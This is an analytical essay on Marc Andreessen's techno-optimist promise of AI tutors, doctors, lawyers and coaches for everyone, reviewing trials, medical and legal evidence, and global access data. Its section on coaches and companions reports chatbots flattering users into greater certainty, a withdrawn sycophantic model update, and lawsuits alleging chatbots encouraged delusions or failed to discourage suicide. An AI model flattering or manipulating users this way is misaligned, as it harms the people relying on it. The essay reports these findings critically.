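# Marc Andreessen and the techno-optimists on AI as a tutor, adviser and helper for everyone

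## What Andreessen promised and who shares the view

Marc Andreessen is an American venture capitalist who argues that artificial intelligence will give every child a tutor and every person an adviser, and that governments should not stand in its way. He helped write Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, co-founded the browser company Netscape in the 1990s, and in 2009 founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Ben Horowitz. The firm raises money from outside investors, buys stakes in young technology companies, many of which make AI products, and profits if they grow. In medicine alone, a16z has backed Hippocratic AI, Ambience Healthcare and Abridge, according to The Next Web's *Marc Andreessen says ChatGPT beats 99% of doctors. The evidence says no* (2026). Andreessen therefore earns more if the public shares his view. This financial interest is a reason to check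 his claims, but it doesn't show whether they are true.

Andreessen's general outlook is techno-optimism, the view that technology, spread by free markets, is the main source of human progress and should advance faster. He set it out in three texts in 2023.

### Three texts

The first, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), appeared on 6 June 2023. ChatGPT was six months old, and a week earlier several hundred researchers and executives had signed a public statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Andreessen wanted to push back. He told the technology analyst Ben Thompson that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). His essay addressed five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality,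 or help bad people do bad things. He rejected the first four and accepted the last. To deal with misuse, he proposed enforcing existing criminal law, banning new bad uses as they appear, and having governments work with companies on AI for defence. He thought the greatest danger was that China might win the AI race.

The second text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023, is written as a creed. Andreessen begins many sentences with "We believe" and covers subjects from markets to nuclear power to the settlement of other planets. He barely mentions personal helpers. He presents AI as a "universal problem solver", one part of a much larger programme of growth, and invites readers to become allies.

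Eight days later, on 24 October, Andreessen addressed lawmakers at the second of the US Senate's AI Insight Forums, which dealt with innovation. The forums were closed sessions at which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues heard from outside experts. *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Schumer's office, lists Andreessen's statement directly after Schumer's, along with statements from the trade unions' technology institute and EleutherAI, a group that builds freely available models. In his written statement, Andreessen repeated the promises he had made in June, including the AI tutor and adviser, as part of an argument about policy.

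### The promises

The June wording is extravagant but specific about who gets what. Andreessen wrote that every child will have a tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable, infinitely helpful" and that stays with the child throughout their development, offering "the machine version of infinite love". Every person will have an "assistant/coach/mentor/trainer/advisor/therapist" with the same four qualities. Scientists will have an "assistant/collaborator/partner", and artists, engineers, businesspeople, doctors and caregivers will have the equivalent in their own work. He promised the same to leaders, including chief executives, officials, athletic coaches and teachers, and thought their helpers might matter most because a leader's better decisions affect everyone under them. Teachers would therefore get an assistant while their pupils get a tutor,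 but he did not say how the two would divide the work or when any of this would happen.

The June list promises an AI assistant for each doctor, not an AI doctor or lawyer for each person. Elsewhere in the essay, Andreessen added that medical chatbots already showed more empathy than human physicians. He later went further on the podcast of his firm, a16z, predicting "AI doctors that are better than the best human doctors". In a May 2026 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, he presented AI as a way for individuals to do what once took teams of experts. a16z's summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026) includes the phrase "universal layer of cognitive augmentation". He is vaguest about AI lawyers. The summary of *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) lists law among the industries that AI could transform as it widens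 access to expertise, but does not promise everyone a lawyer.

By the summer of 2026 Andreessen was saying that AI was already better than doctors. In the Rogan interview he said that 99% of the time AI gave him a better answer than he would get from "basically almost any expert". The New York Post turned this into a claim that ChatGPT beats 99% of doctors, as The Next Web noted. On 11 July Andreessen made a stronger claim himself, writing on X that "AI is already a better doctor than 99.99% of human doctors." He was reposting Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Benzinga's *Marc Andreessen Says AI Is 'Already a Better Doctor'* (2026). Altman had written that physicians found fewer flaws in answers from GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had put on general release two days before, than in answers written by physicians.

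Altman was describing a blinded comparison, in which physicians graded answers without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They gave about 20,000 ratings on hard tasks. OpenAI had run a similar test on an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant, and explained the method in more detail. It asked physicians to respond to representative health conversations with unlimited time and full internet access, but no AI. A separate panel then compared their answers with the models' on accuracy, completeness, communication and helpfulness, across 3,500 responses, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the new flagship scored 60.5% on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of health tasks, against 49.5% for GPT-5.5.

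This is a strong result, though the physicians worked under easier conditions than they would in a clinic. But the graders compared written answers, and counting the flaws in those answers cannot show what share of doctors a model surpasses. The 99.99% figure is Andreessen's own and does not come from OpenAI's test. The United States has roughly a million practising physicians, so that figure would mean only about a hundred are still better than the model. The evidence on whether patients who consult these systems end up healthier is mixed.

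### The argument in four premises

Andreessen wrote as an essayist and never numbered his steps. Four claims carry the argument for AI helpers, by which I mean systems that teach, advise or assist one person:

1. More intelligence improves nearly every outcome in life, and AI helpers supply it. In June Andreessen called the first half of this "the most validated core conclusion of social science" and ran through income, health, longevity, parenting and life satisfaction.
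2. Sellers' self-interest will bring the helpers to everyone. The largest market for any product is the whole world, so greedy companies will cut prices until "everyone gets the thing".
3. AI stays a tool that people own and control. It is mathematics and code, it wants nothing, and it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will".
4. Regulation mainly shields incumbents, the established companies and professions that gain when newcomers stay out, and delay costs lives. Sincere reformers give cover to firms that want protection from competitors, and in the manifesto he described deaths that AI could have prevented as "a form of murder".

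Andreessen's first premise relies on research showing that more intelligent people tend to do better. Having access to intelligence, as a child with a brilliant tutor does, is different from being intelligent. The tutor might help the child a lot or a little, or might replace the effort by which the child would have learned. Andreessen treats it as obvious that access brings the same benefits, but this is an empirical question, and the answer could differ for tutoring, medicine and companionship.

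Andreessen's argument depends on the third premise more than his brief treatment of it suggests. Going faster brings the benefits sooner if people stay in control, but it is dangerous if they don't, however cheap the tutors are. Andreessen is confident because evolution gave animals a drive to survive and gave AI none, so he considers the fear of murderous machines a "category error". That answers the worry that a machine will come to hate us, but not the worry that a system will do damage while pursuing a goal somebody gave it, which it could do without hating anyone or being alive.

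Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who wrote his objections in the margins of Andreessen's June essay, saw a bait-and-switch here. Andreessen credits AI with compassion and even love when he promises benefits, but describes it as only code when he discusses the risks. I think Jacobs is half right. Both descriptions can be true, because a program can produce patient replies without feeling patient. But then "infinitely compassionate" describes how the product behaves, and Andreessen doesn't ask what makes it behave that way or whether it always will, though its safety depends on the answers.

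### Effective accelerationism and Nick Land

Andreessen's closest allies in 2023 were the mostly anonymous members of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible and opposes efforts to slow them down. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry that AI could end humanity. Four writers using pseudonyms launched e/acc in a newsletter in May 2022. Two of them, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, became its main theorists. In December 2023 the magazine Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

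The e/acc writers base their case on physics. The biologist and physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter in a flow of energy tends to organise itself into structures that dissipate the energy more effectively, and that life may have begun this way. The e/acc writers infer that life and civilisation serve a tendency of the universe itself, and that humanity should go along with it by using ever more energy. They measure success on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they command, and they see AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every area as the next step. They mostly consider the risk of extinction negligible, and they expect many AIs competing in a market to be safer than a few under government control. Their inference from physics to ethics is weak, because even if matter does tend to dissipate energy, it doesn't follow that people ought to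 help it do so.

E/acc draws on the British philosopher Nick Land, who since the 1990s has described capitalism and technology as a single process that drives itself, using humans as material without being under their control. Land believes this process will end with the disintegration of the human species, but he does not consider that a reason to stop it.

Andreessen added "e/acc" to his social media profile in 2023 and ended the manifesto with a list of "patron saints" in place of endnotes. The list begins with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord and later includes Nick Land, Adam Smith, Ada Lovelace and the fictional character John Galt. Andreessen also took a central term from Land, the "techno-capital machine", which he uses to mean technology and markets working together.

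He then gave the term the opposite meaning. "It serves us," he wrote of the machine, and he insisted that people will always be the masters of technology. His hopes for the future also center on people. He wants a population of 50 billion or more, on Earth and eventually beyond it, because he counts people as the ultimate resource. Verdon and bayeslord had written in July 2022 that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biology as the carrier of intelligence and life, which leaves room for machines to succeed us, but Andreessen's view does not allow for that. In the manifesto, though, he only asserts that the machine serves us and never answers Land's reasons for thinking that it serves itself. A reader who took Land seriously would have to doubt the third premise.

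### Other optimists

People can expect universal AI tutors or doctors without sharing any of this philosophy or Andreessen's politics. In a TED talk in spring 2023, before either of Andreessen's essays, Sal Khan proposed giving every student on the planet an AI tutor. Khan founded Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons and was already testing such a tutor, Khanmigo. He opposed a halt to AI development because he thought only rule-followers would stop, but he asked for guardrails and for reasonable regulation as problems arise.

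Altman made much the same promise in his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, saying that children would have virtual tutors in any subject, in any language, and at whatever pace they need. His position on regulation has changed. In May 2023 he urged senators to create an agency to license the most powerful models, but two years later he told them that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

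The investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, has predicted nearly free AI doctors and tutors for everyone. He and Andreessen argued publicly in March 2024 over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Khosla asked whether Andreessen would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. Andreessen wants no regulatory barriers to such models.

So the first premise has far more supporters than the fourth. Khan shares Andreessen's hope for an AI tutor, in almost the same words, but still expects rules.

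### The manifesto as a doctrine

Critics in October 2023 paid less attention to AI tutors than to the manifesto's section on enemies. Andreessen wrote that the enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, and that a "mass demoralization campaign" had been running against technology for six decades. He said it operated under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "trust and safety", the usual term for the teams that deal with abuse on online platforms. VentureBeat put the enemies in its headline and described the text as a sharp rebuke of people who worry about the effects of rapid technological change. Andreessen did not always keep ideas and people separate. He wrote that those who hold the bad ideas suffer from *ressentiment*, "a witches' brew of resentment, bitterness, and rage", and in June he had called concern about AI risk a cult.

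One passage drew attention because it paraphrases the Futurist Manifesto of 1909, by the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti. Andreessen, who called his source "a manifesto of a different time and place", wrote that beauty exists only in struggle and that technology must be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". Marinetti had written this about poetry. His manifesto also glorified war, and ten years later he helped write the founding programme of Italian Fascism. Andreessen lists Marinetti among his patron saints. The borrowing doesn't make Andreessen a fascist, and much of his manifesto praises free speech, open inquiry and liberal democracy. But Marinetti is an odd choice for a text that names authoritarianism as an enemy.

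Andreessen also maintained that techno-optimism is "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", with adherents on the left and the right. Fortune (2023) disagreed, calling the manifesto more than anything "a political-economic tract" that defended infinite growth and libertarian capitalism. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, a post on a technology blog, called it a set of right-libertarian fantasies, stated in absolute terms and resting on a deeply pessimistic view of the world. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described it as an attack on efforts to regulate technology, written by a man Schumer listened to. The text supports the critics' view that the manifesto is political. Andreessen rejected a universal basic income, named socialism and "statism" as enemies, and held that free markets are the best way to organise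 an economy. He did allow that markets can pay for a welfare state, so his politics are less purely libertarian than Fortune suggested. In July 2024 he and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump for president, with technology policy among their main reasons.

Some who shared his hopes were also uneasy. In *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*, Jones (2023) described other industry figures, including Altman, making a case for technology that same week without relying on the manifesto. Thompson was friendlier, at least to the June essay, and wrote in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* that he generally agreed with Andreessen about AI.

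Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) defended their position within days. In *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist*, they took questions from listeners and argued that technology raises the quality of life and lifts up marginalised communities, so pessimism about it harms people too. a16z released the episode again on 1 January 2026, which suggests they still stood by the argument.

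## Does a personal AI tutor, doctor, lawyer or coach leave people better off?

The claim that an AI helper "works" can mean several things. The model may do well alone, as when it passes a medical exam. A person may do well while using it, as when a pupil finishes more homework with a chatbot. Or the person may be better off later, as when the pupil does better in an exam taken without the chatbot, or a patient recovers. Andreessen promised people better lives, so his first premise needs evidence about how they fare later, but most of the famous results are about models working alone.

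### Tutors

Andreessen has since backed his promise of a tutor for every child with a well-known finding from education research, the "two sigma" effect. He cited it on a podcast in January 2026, according to *Time to Build* (Nielsen, 2026), an admirer's paraphrase of the interview. Sigma stands for a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. Andreessen argued that one-to-one tutoring routinely raises results by two standard deviations, that royal families always knew this (Aristotle taught Alexander the Great), and that AI makes it affordable for everyone else.

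In 1984 the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that individual tutoring raised pupils' scores by two standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil to about the 98th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. He relied on experiments by two of his doctoral students, who taught schoolchildren probability or map-making for about three weeks. But the tutored pupils also took frequent quizzes and went back over their mistakes until they reached a high mark. Classes that got the quizzes and corrections without individual tutors gained about one standard deviation, so tutoring explains perhaps half of Bloom's result.

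Later reviews of human tutoring found much smaller effects than the one Andreessen cited. *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring* (VanLehn, 2011) put the average at 0.79 standard deviations. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2020) pooled 96 randomised trials and found an effect of 0.37, enough to move an average pupil to about the 64th percentile. That is still a large effect for a school programme, and an AI tutor that matched it would be a real achievement.

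The first careful trials of AI tutors used GPT-4 and had opposite results. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught two physics lessons to 194 Harvard undergraduates. Each student took one lesson in class and the other at home with an AI tutor. The students learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The researchers had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to help one step at a time.

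Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils maths practice. Some had an ordinary AI chat window, some had a version that offered teachers' hints instead of answers, and some had only their books. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chat did 48% better than those with only books, and pupils with the hinting version did 127% better. Then everyone sat an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chat scored 17% below the book group, while those who had used the hinting version scored about the same as the book group, despite doing much better in practice.

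Trials of newer models have mostly gone better. In *StudentBench* (2026), Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues gave 2,383 students an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with an expert human tutor on a video call, or an hour of unrelated videos. The students took matched versions of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, before and after. The AI tutors ran on models ranging from the small, open-weight Gemma 4 31B to GPT-5.5 Pro. On average, students with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than students who watched videos, or between one and a half and two extra correct answers out of 27. The AI and human tutors did equally well overall, although Northcutt and colleagues could not establish this for the verbal questions. Gemma did as well as the human tutors overall, at a computing cost of about seven cents per session.

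This trial is good evidence for Andreessen, but it also shows that two sigma is far from realistic. The advantage over no tutoring was a little under 0.4 standard deviations of the students' gains, close to what the reviews of human tutoring suggest. The students took the second test right after the lesson, so the trial didn't measure how much they retained. Northcutt and colleagues work for Handshake AI, which sells training data to AI developers.

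Longer classroom trials have found gains of a similar size. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial in which Nigerian secondary pupils used Microsoft Copilot, built on GPT-4, in after-school English sessions for six weeks. Their English scores rose 0.23 standard deviations more than those of pupils who had no extra sessions, though some of that gain may come from the extra teaching time.

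*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes how Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI avoided this problem in Sierra Leone. They assigned 48 maths classes, with 1,763 pupils, either to continue as usual or to use Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro and then with 3.0 Pro. An outside firm wrote and ran the tests. The Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to the 60th percentile.

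The best evidence about later performance comes from universities. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,200 students over three terms. Instructors designed their own AI tools, including practice tutors, coaching agents and simulated clients to interview, and most made students attempt a problem before they saw the answer. Scores on exams without AI, usually on paper in a supervised room, rose by 0.32 standard deviations. The margin of error is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59, and Li and colleagues could not tell which designs worked.

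In all three of these trials, a teacher chose the material and decided when students used the AI. Google and the maths platform Eedi supervised the AI more closely in an earlier British trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Human tutors checked each message before any of the 165 pupils saw it, and the pupils did at least as well as others who chatted with human tutors. These results support using AI as part of a lesson, but they are much weaker evidence for Andreessen's tutor, which stays by the child's side without a teacher involved.

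Adults can sometimes learn using AI without a teacher. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), access to AI during one study session raised test scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and some of the gain remained a week later. But students with access were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated the initial gain.

Some recent results are bad. Jing Liu of the University of Maryland randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add the university's own AI assistant to their classes in autumn 2025. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), the assistant reduced students' engagement and hurt their grades.

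Reviewers disagree about what the evidence shows overall. In March 2026, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues) found only 20 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect. By November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford had updated the review and found 52 such studies in a repository of 1,686 papers. They concluded that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand material than those who have it do the work, but that neither use helps consistently. The follow-up tests that showed gains took place between three days and a week later, so lasting gains remain unproven.

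The economist David Deming is more hopeful, though he was pessimistic in January. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, Deming (2026) counted 49 broadly positive studies out of 75, with 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. To check whether researchers were hiding failures, he looked at 14 studies whose authors had registered their plans in advance, and found nearly the same share of positive results. This check is sensible, but the sample is small, and a count of positive studies doesn't show how large or lasting the gains are. Pooled estimates are no more reliable for now, because *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports that an audit found serious flaws in the studies that combine this research.

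Andreessen promised a tutor for every child, but the evidence that every child would benefit is weaker than the averages suggest. In Sierra Leone, the pupils who were already good at maths gained most. The trial's estimates imply that a pupil who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. Many children also don't use educational software when they have it. Researchers call this the "five-percent problem" because only about 5% use a program as directed. An AI maths tutor called Goblins did better in Arizona, where half of 6,000 middle-school pupils solved at least two problems a week, but Barshay notes that only 6% used it for half an hour a week. Andreessen said in the January interview that AI is the great enabler for children with initiative. That is probably right, but it leaves open how much AI would help other children.

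### Doctors

General AI models are now very good at written medical cases. One example is OpenAI's blinded test of GPT-5.6. Another is *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), in which Brodeur and colleagues compared the company's older o1-preview with physicians. A later version of the paper added real patients from a Boston emergency department. Reviewers who did not know the source of each diagnosis rated the model's diagnoses above those of two attending physicians.

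In both comparisons, somebody competent had already written down the patient's problem. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when ordinary people have to describe the problem themselves. They gave 1,298 British adults short medical scenarios to act out and asked them to name the likely conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

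When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversation with participants, that fell to between about two thirds and three quarters of cases, because people left out symptoms or the models misread them. The participants then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Only about a third of the conditions the models raised were correct, which may help explain why participants often failed to pick out the right one. People without a chatbot did better at naming conditions and about equally well at deciding what to do. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

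GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully. So these numbers don't measure how well GPT-5.6 would do. They do show that a model's score alone is a poor guide to how much it will help its users. Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted the failures.

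Even on its own, a medical chatbot can be much worse at judging urgency than at diagnosis. In early 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, on 60 clinical scenarios. The Next Web reported that the product failed to send 51.6% of true emergencies to the emergency room, including a patient who was going into respiratory failure. Andreessen's own firm, a16z, raised the underlying problem in its newsletter in August 2026, when *The Oracle Problem* asked whether a model is a good doctor or just good at the test. The firm has also invested in Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, and in *Investing in Vals* it described the company's work as building an "independent scorekeeper".

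AI seems to help more reliably when a clinician uses it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports on nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a safety check running on GPT-4o. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the others, but their patients were not clearly more likely to say they felt better afterwards. OpenAI helped run the study. The results fit Andreessen's promise of an assistant for every doctor better than his later claim that AI is already the better doctor.

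### Lawyers and business advisers

For people who now get no help, a cheap AI helper could do the most good by giving legal advice. Many people on low incomes would otherwise have no legal adviser. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough for 92% of their serious civil legal problems.

AI has helped some people in court. NBC News reported in 2025 that Lynn White, a Californian who was behind on her rent, used the AI services ChatGPT and Perplexity to fight an eviction without a lawyer and won on appeal. There are also many failures. By late 2025, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin held more than 600 court cases involving material that AI invented, often citations to cases that don't exist. Many of the people responsible were representing themselves. Software made for lawyers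 has the same fault. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested leading legal research tools and found that they gave invented or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of questions. The products tested are now out of date, but a person without legal training would still find it hard to notice a false citation.

One tenant's win and a list of court sanctions don't show how people do on average. Finding that out would take a trial that gave some unrepresented people an AI adviser and compared their results in court with those of similar people who had none. There seems to be no good evidence of that kind yet, so the case for AI lawyers rests mainly on how little legal help people have now.

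Business advice has a better test. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Otis and colleagues offered Kenyan small-business owners a GPT-4 adviser over WhatsApp and followed their revenue and profit for several months. On average, the adviser made no difference. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those that had been struggling did about 8% worse. In a later version of the paper, the researchers traced the gap to which advice the owners chose to follow and how they carried it out. For example, an owner who knows the trade can ignore a bad suggestion to cut prices. The study is the strongest evidence against Andreessen's inference that people with access to AI will benefit from it, because the struggling owners had the same adviser as the others and ended up worse off.

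### Coaches and companions

The best result for emotional support comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to deliver therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) enrolled 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Half used Therabot for four weeks and the rest joined a waiting list. Among users diagnosed with depression, symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average, much more than in the waiting group. But the team had trained older open-weight models on therapy conversations written by experts, and staff monitored the exchanges for danger. A waiting list is also an easy comparison, since people who get any attention tend to improve. The trials of AI well-being tools that Walker and colleagues reviewed found some benefits for college students' resilience and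 social connection, but no effects on depression, anxiety or stress.

Most people use general chatbots, and the companies that make these have a commercial reason to please users. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. The researchers then had participants discuss one of their own real quarrels with either a flattering or a more neutral chatbot. After flattery, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering replies as better and trusted them more, so a company that trains its model on users' approval will tend to make it more flattering. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o within days and admitted that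 it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% said they had used AI as a companion and 68% said they had asked it for advice, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people have more reason to seek out a companion, so this doesn't show that AI made them lonely. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person.

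The most serious accusations are now in court. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Even if the states prove their allegations, lawsuits can't show how common such harm is or how many people ChatGPT has helped.

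They do bear on Alan Jacobs's complaint that Andreessen treats AI as compassionate one moment and as mere code the next. Jacobs recalled a chatbot that had urged a journalist to leave his wife. He expected Andreessen to dismiss this by saying that the program was only processing text and had no intentions, and asked why its kind words should then count as virtue.

An optimist can answer that only the effect on the user matters. If a frightened person feels calmer and copes better after talking to a chatbot, it matters little whether the program felt anything, and the Therabot trial gives this answer some support. It is a good answer, but it means Andreessen can't infer from kind replies that users benefit. Participants in the flattery experiments liked and trusted the chatbot that left them less willing to repair a relationship. The Turkish pupils also had a patient helper that gave them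 what they asked for, and they learned less.

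## Will everyone get a helper, and who will profit from it and control it?

Access to AI, wealth from it and power over it are separate things, though Andreessen tends to treat them as one. A family could have a free AI tutor without owning any of the company that runs it, or own shares in the company without having any say over what the tutor tells the children. Andreessen argues that AI won't concentrate wealth because everyone will have AI, and he says little about power except that people will stay in charge.

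### Access

In June 2023, Andreessen argued in answer to Karl Marx that the owner of a technology gains nothing by hoarding it when 8 billion people might buy it. His example was Elon Musk's published 2006 plan for Tesla to build an expensive sports car, use the money to build an affordable car, then use that money to build a cheaper one. Musk became the richest man in the world this way. Microsoft and Google were already giving their chatbots away, which Andreessen attributed to greed rather than generosity.

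Tesla is a weak example, because its cheapest cars cost more than most people in the world earn in a year. A greedy seller wants every customer who will pay more than it costs to serve them, which for cars excludes most people. Andreessen's argument works better for AI, because serving one more person costs little. The small open-weight model that matched human tutors in the StudentBench trial cost about seven cents a session, or $14 a year for one session on each of 200 school days. That is trivial in a rich country, but the World Bank and UNESCO put education spending in low-income countries at about $55 per child in 2022, and even this tutor would take a quarter of that. Open-weight models also hold prices down, because any company can host the same model and undercut a rival that charges too much.

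In the manifesto, Andreessen made a stronger claim, that rich and poor will have the same AI. He quoted Andy Warhol's remark that "a Coke is a Coke", and that no amount of money can buy the president a better one, and added, "Same for the browser, the smartphone, the chatbot." The best evidence for this came in June 2026, when OpenAI had just given free users GPT-5.5 Instant. The model did about as well on the company's hardest health tests as its frontier reasoning models, so people who paid nothing were getting medical answers close to the best that OpenAI sold. More than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, by OpenAI's count. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) counted at least 1.6 million messages a week about health insurance, a subject on which few people have a paid adviser.

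But free users get this model only up to a limit. Unlike a Coke, a chatbot can give a better answer when more is spent on computation, and companies charge for that. In December 2024 OpenAI introduced a $200-a-month plan for people who wanted to use its strongest models more. Andreessen expects computing power to run short, according to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), and a shortage would give sellers a reason to serve the customers who pay the most first. Some products also start in one country. ChatGPT Health, which connects the chatbot to a user's health information, began its wider launch in July 2026 with American adults only, according to a note on OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026).

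For a while, most people could not get one of the strongest models at any price. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, because the model was unusually good at hacking. The research group Epoch AI later judged that its ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The wait was short and Anthropic had a good reason for the restriction, but in the meantime the selected organisations had a capability that nobody else could buy, unlike Warhol's Coke, which is the same for everyone. Governments have also limited releases.

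Microsoft publishes the most complete figures on who uses AI. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period, using data from its own software adjusted for each country's devices and internet access. The figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and, for the latest quarter, from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news item on Microsoft's next report. The Global North is roughly the world's richer countries.

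| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

Microsoft describes the gap between North and South as widening, and it has grown from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points. But use has risen by about a quarter in both regions, so the North's rate is still about 1.8 times the South's.

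Much of the gap comes from differences in internet access and digital skills, which AI companies don't sell. Andreessen listed the internet among the technologies that everyone eventually got, but only 65.7% of people in the Global South use it, against 90.1% in the North. Fewer than half of people in the South have basic digital skills. Income also matters. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a strong correlation between a country's AI use and its GDP in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, and according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, the gap widens sharply in countries with a GDP below $20,000 per person.

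The most encouraging part of this evidence for Andreessen concerns language. Microsoft found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, used AI less than their income and internet access would predict. Companies have since made their models much better in languages other than English, and use has jumped in several countries that benefited. South Korea's rate rose from 30.7% in late 2025 to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026, and Laos's rose by 31% between mid-2025 and early 2026. A seller who wants more customers would aim for this kind of growth, although South Korea is a much more attractive market than Malawi.

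Use is also low where access is easy. Only 33% of working-age Americans used AI in the latest quarter, although nearly all could have used a free chatbot. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* describes a significant divide between urban and rural counties. Microsoft's measure counts a person who asked one question the same as a person who studies with a chatbot every day, so fewer than 18.8% of people have anything like the constant companion Andreessen described.

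Some things that help young people get ahead would be scarce even if everyone had a good AI tutor. In September 2026 a16z announced the Horowitz Andreessen Academy, a private, full-time school in San Francisco for people who have just left high school. In *Incubating The Horowitz Andreessen Academy*, Torenberg (2026) promised mentors, ambitious classmates, and lectures by visitors such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Students may also get to work at partner companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. "Networks and access matter," Torenberg wrote, and he called the friendships that talented teenagers form online real but "thin".

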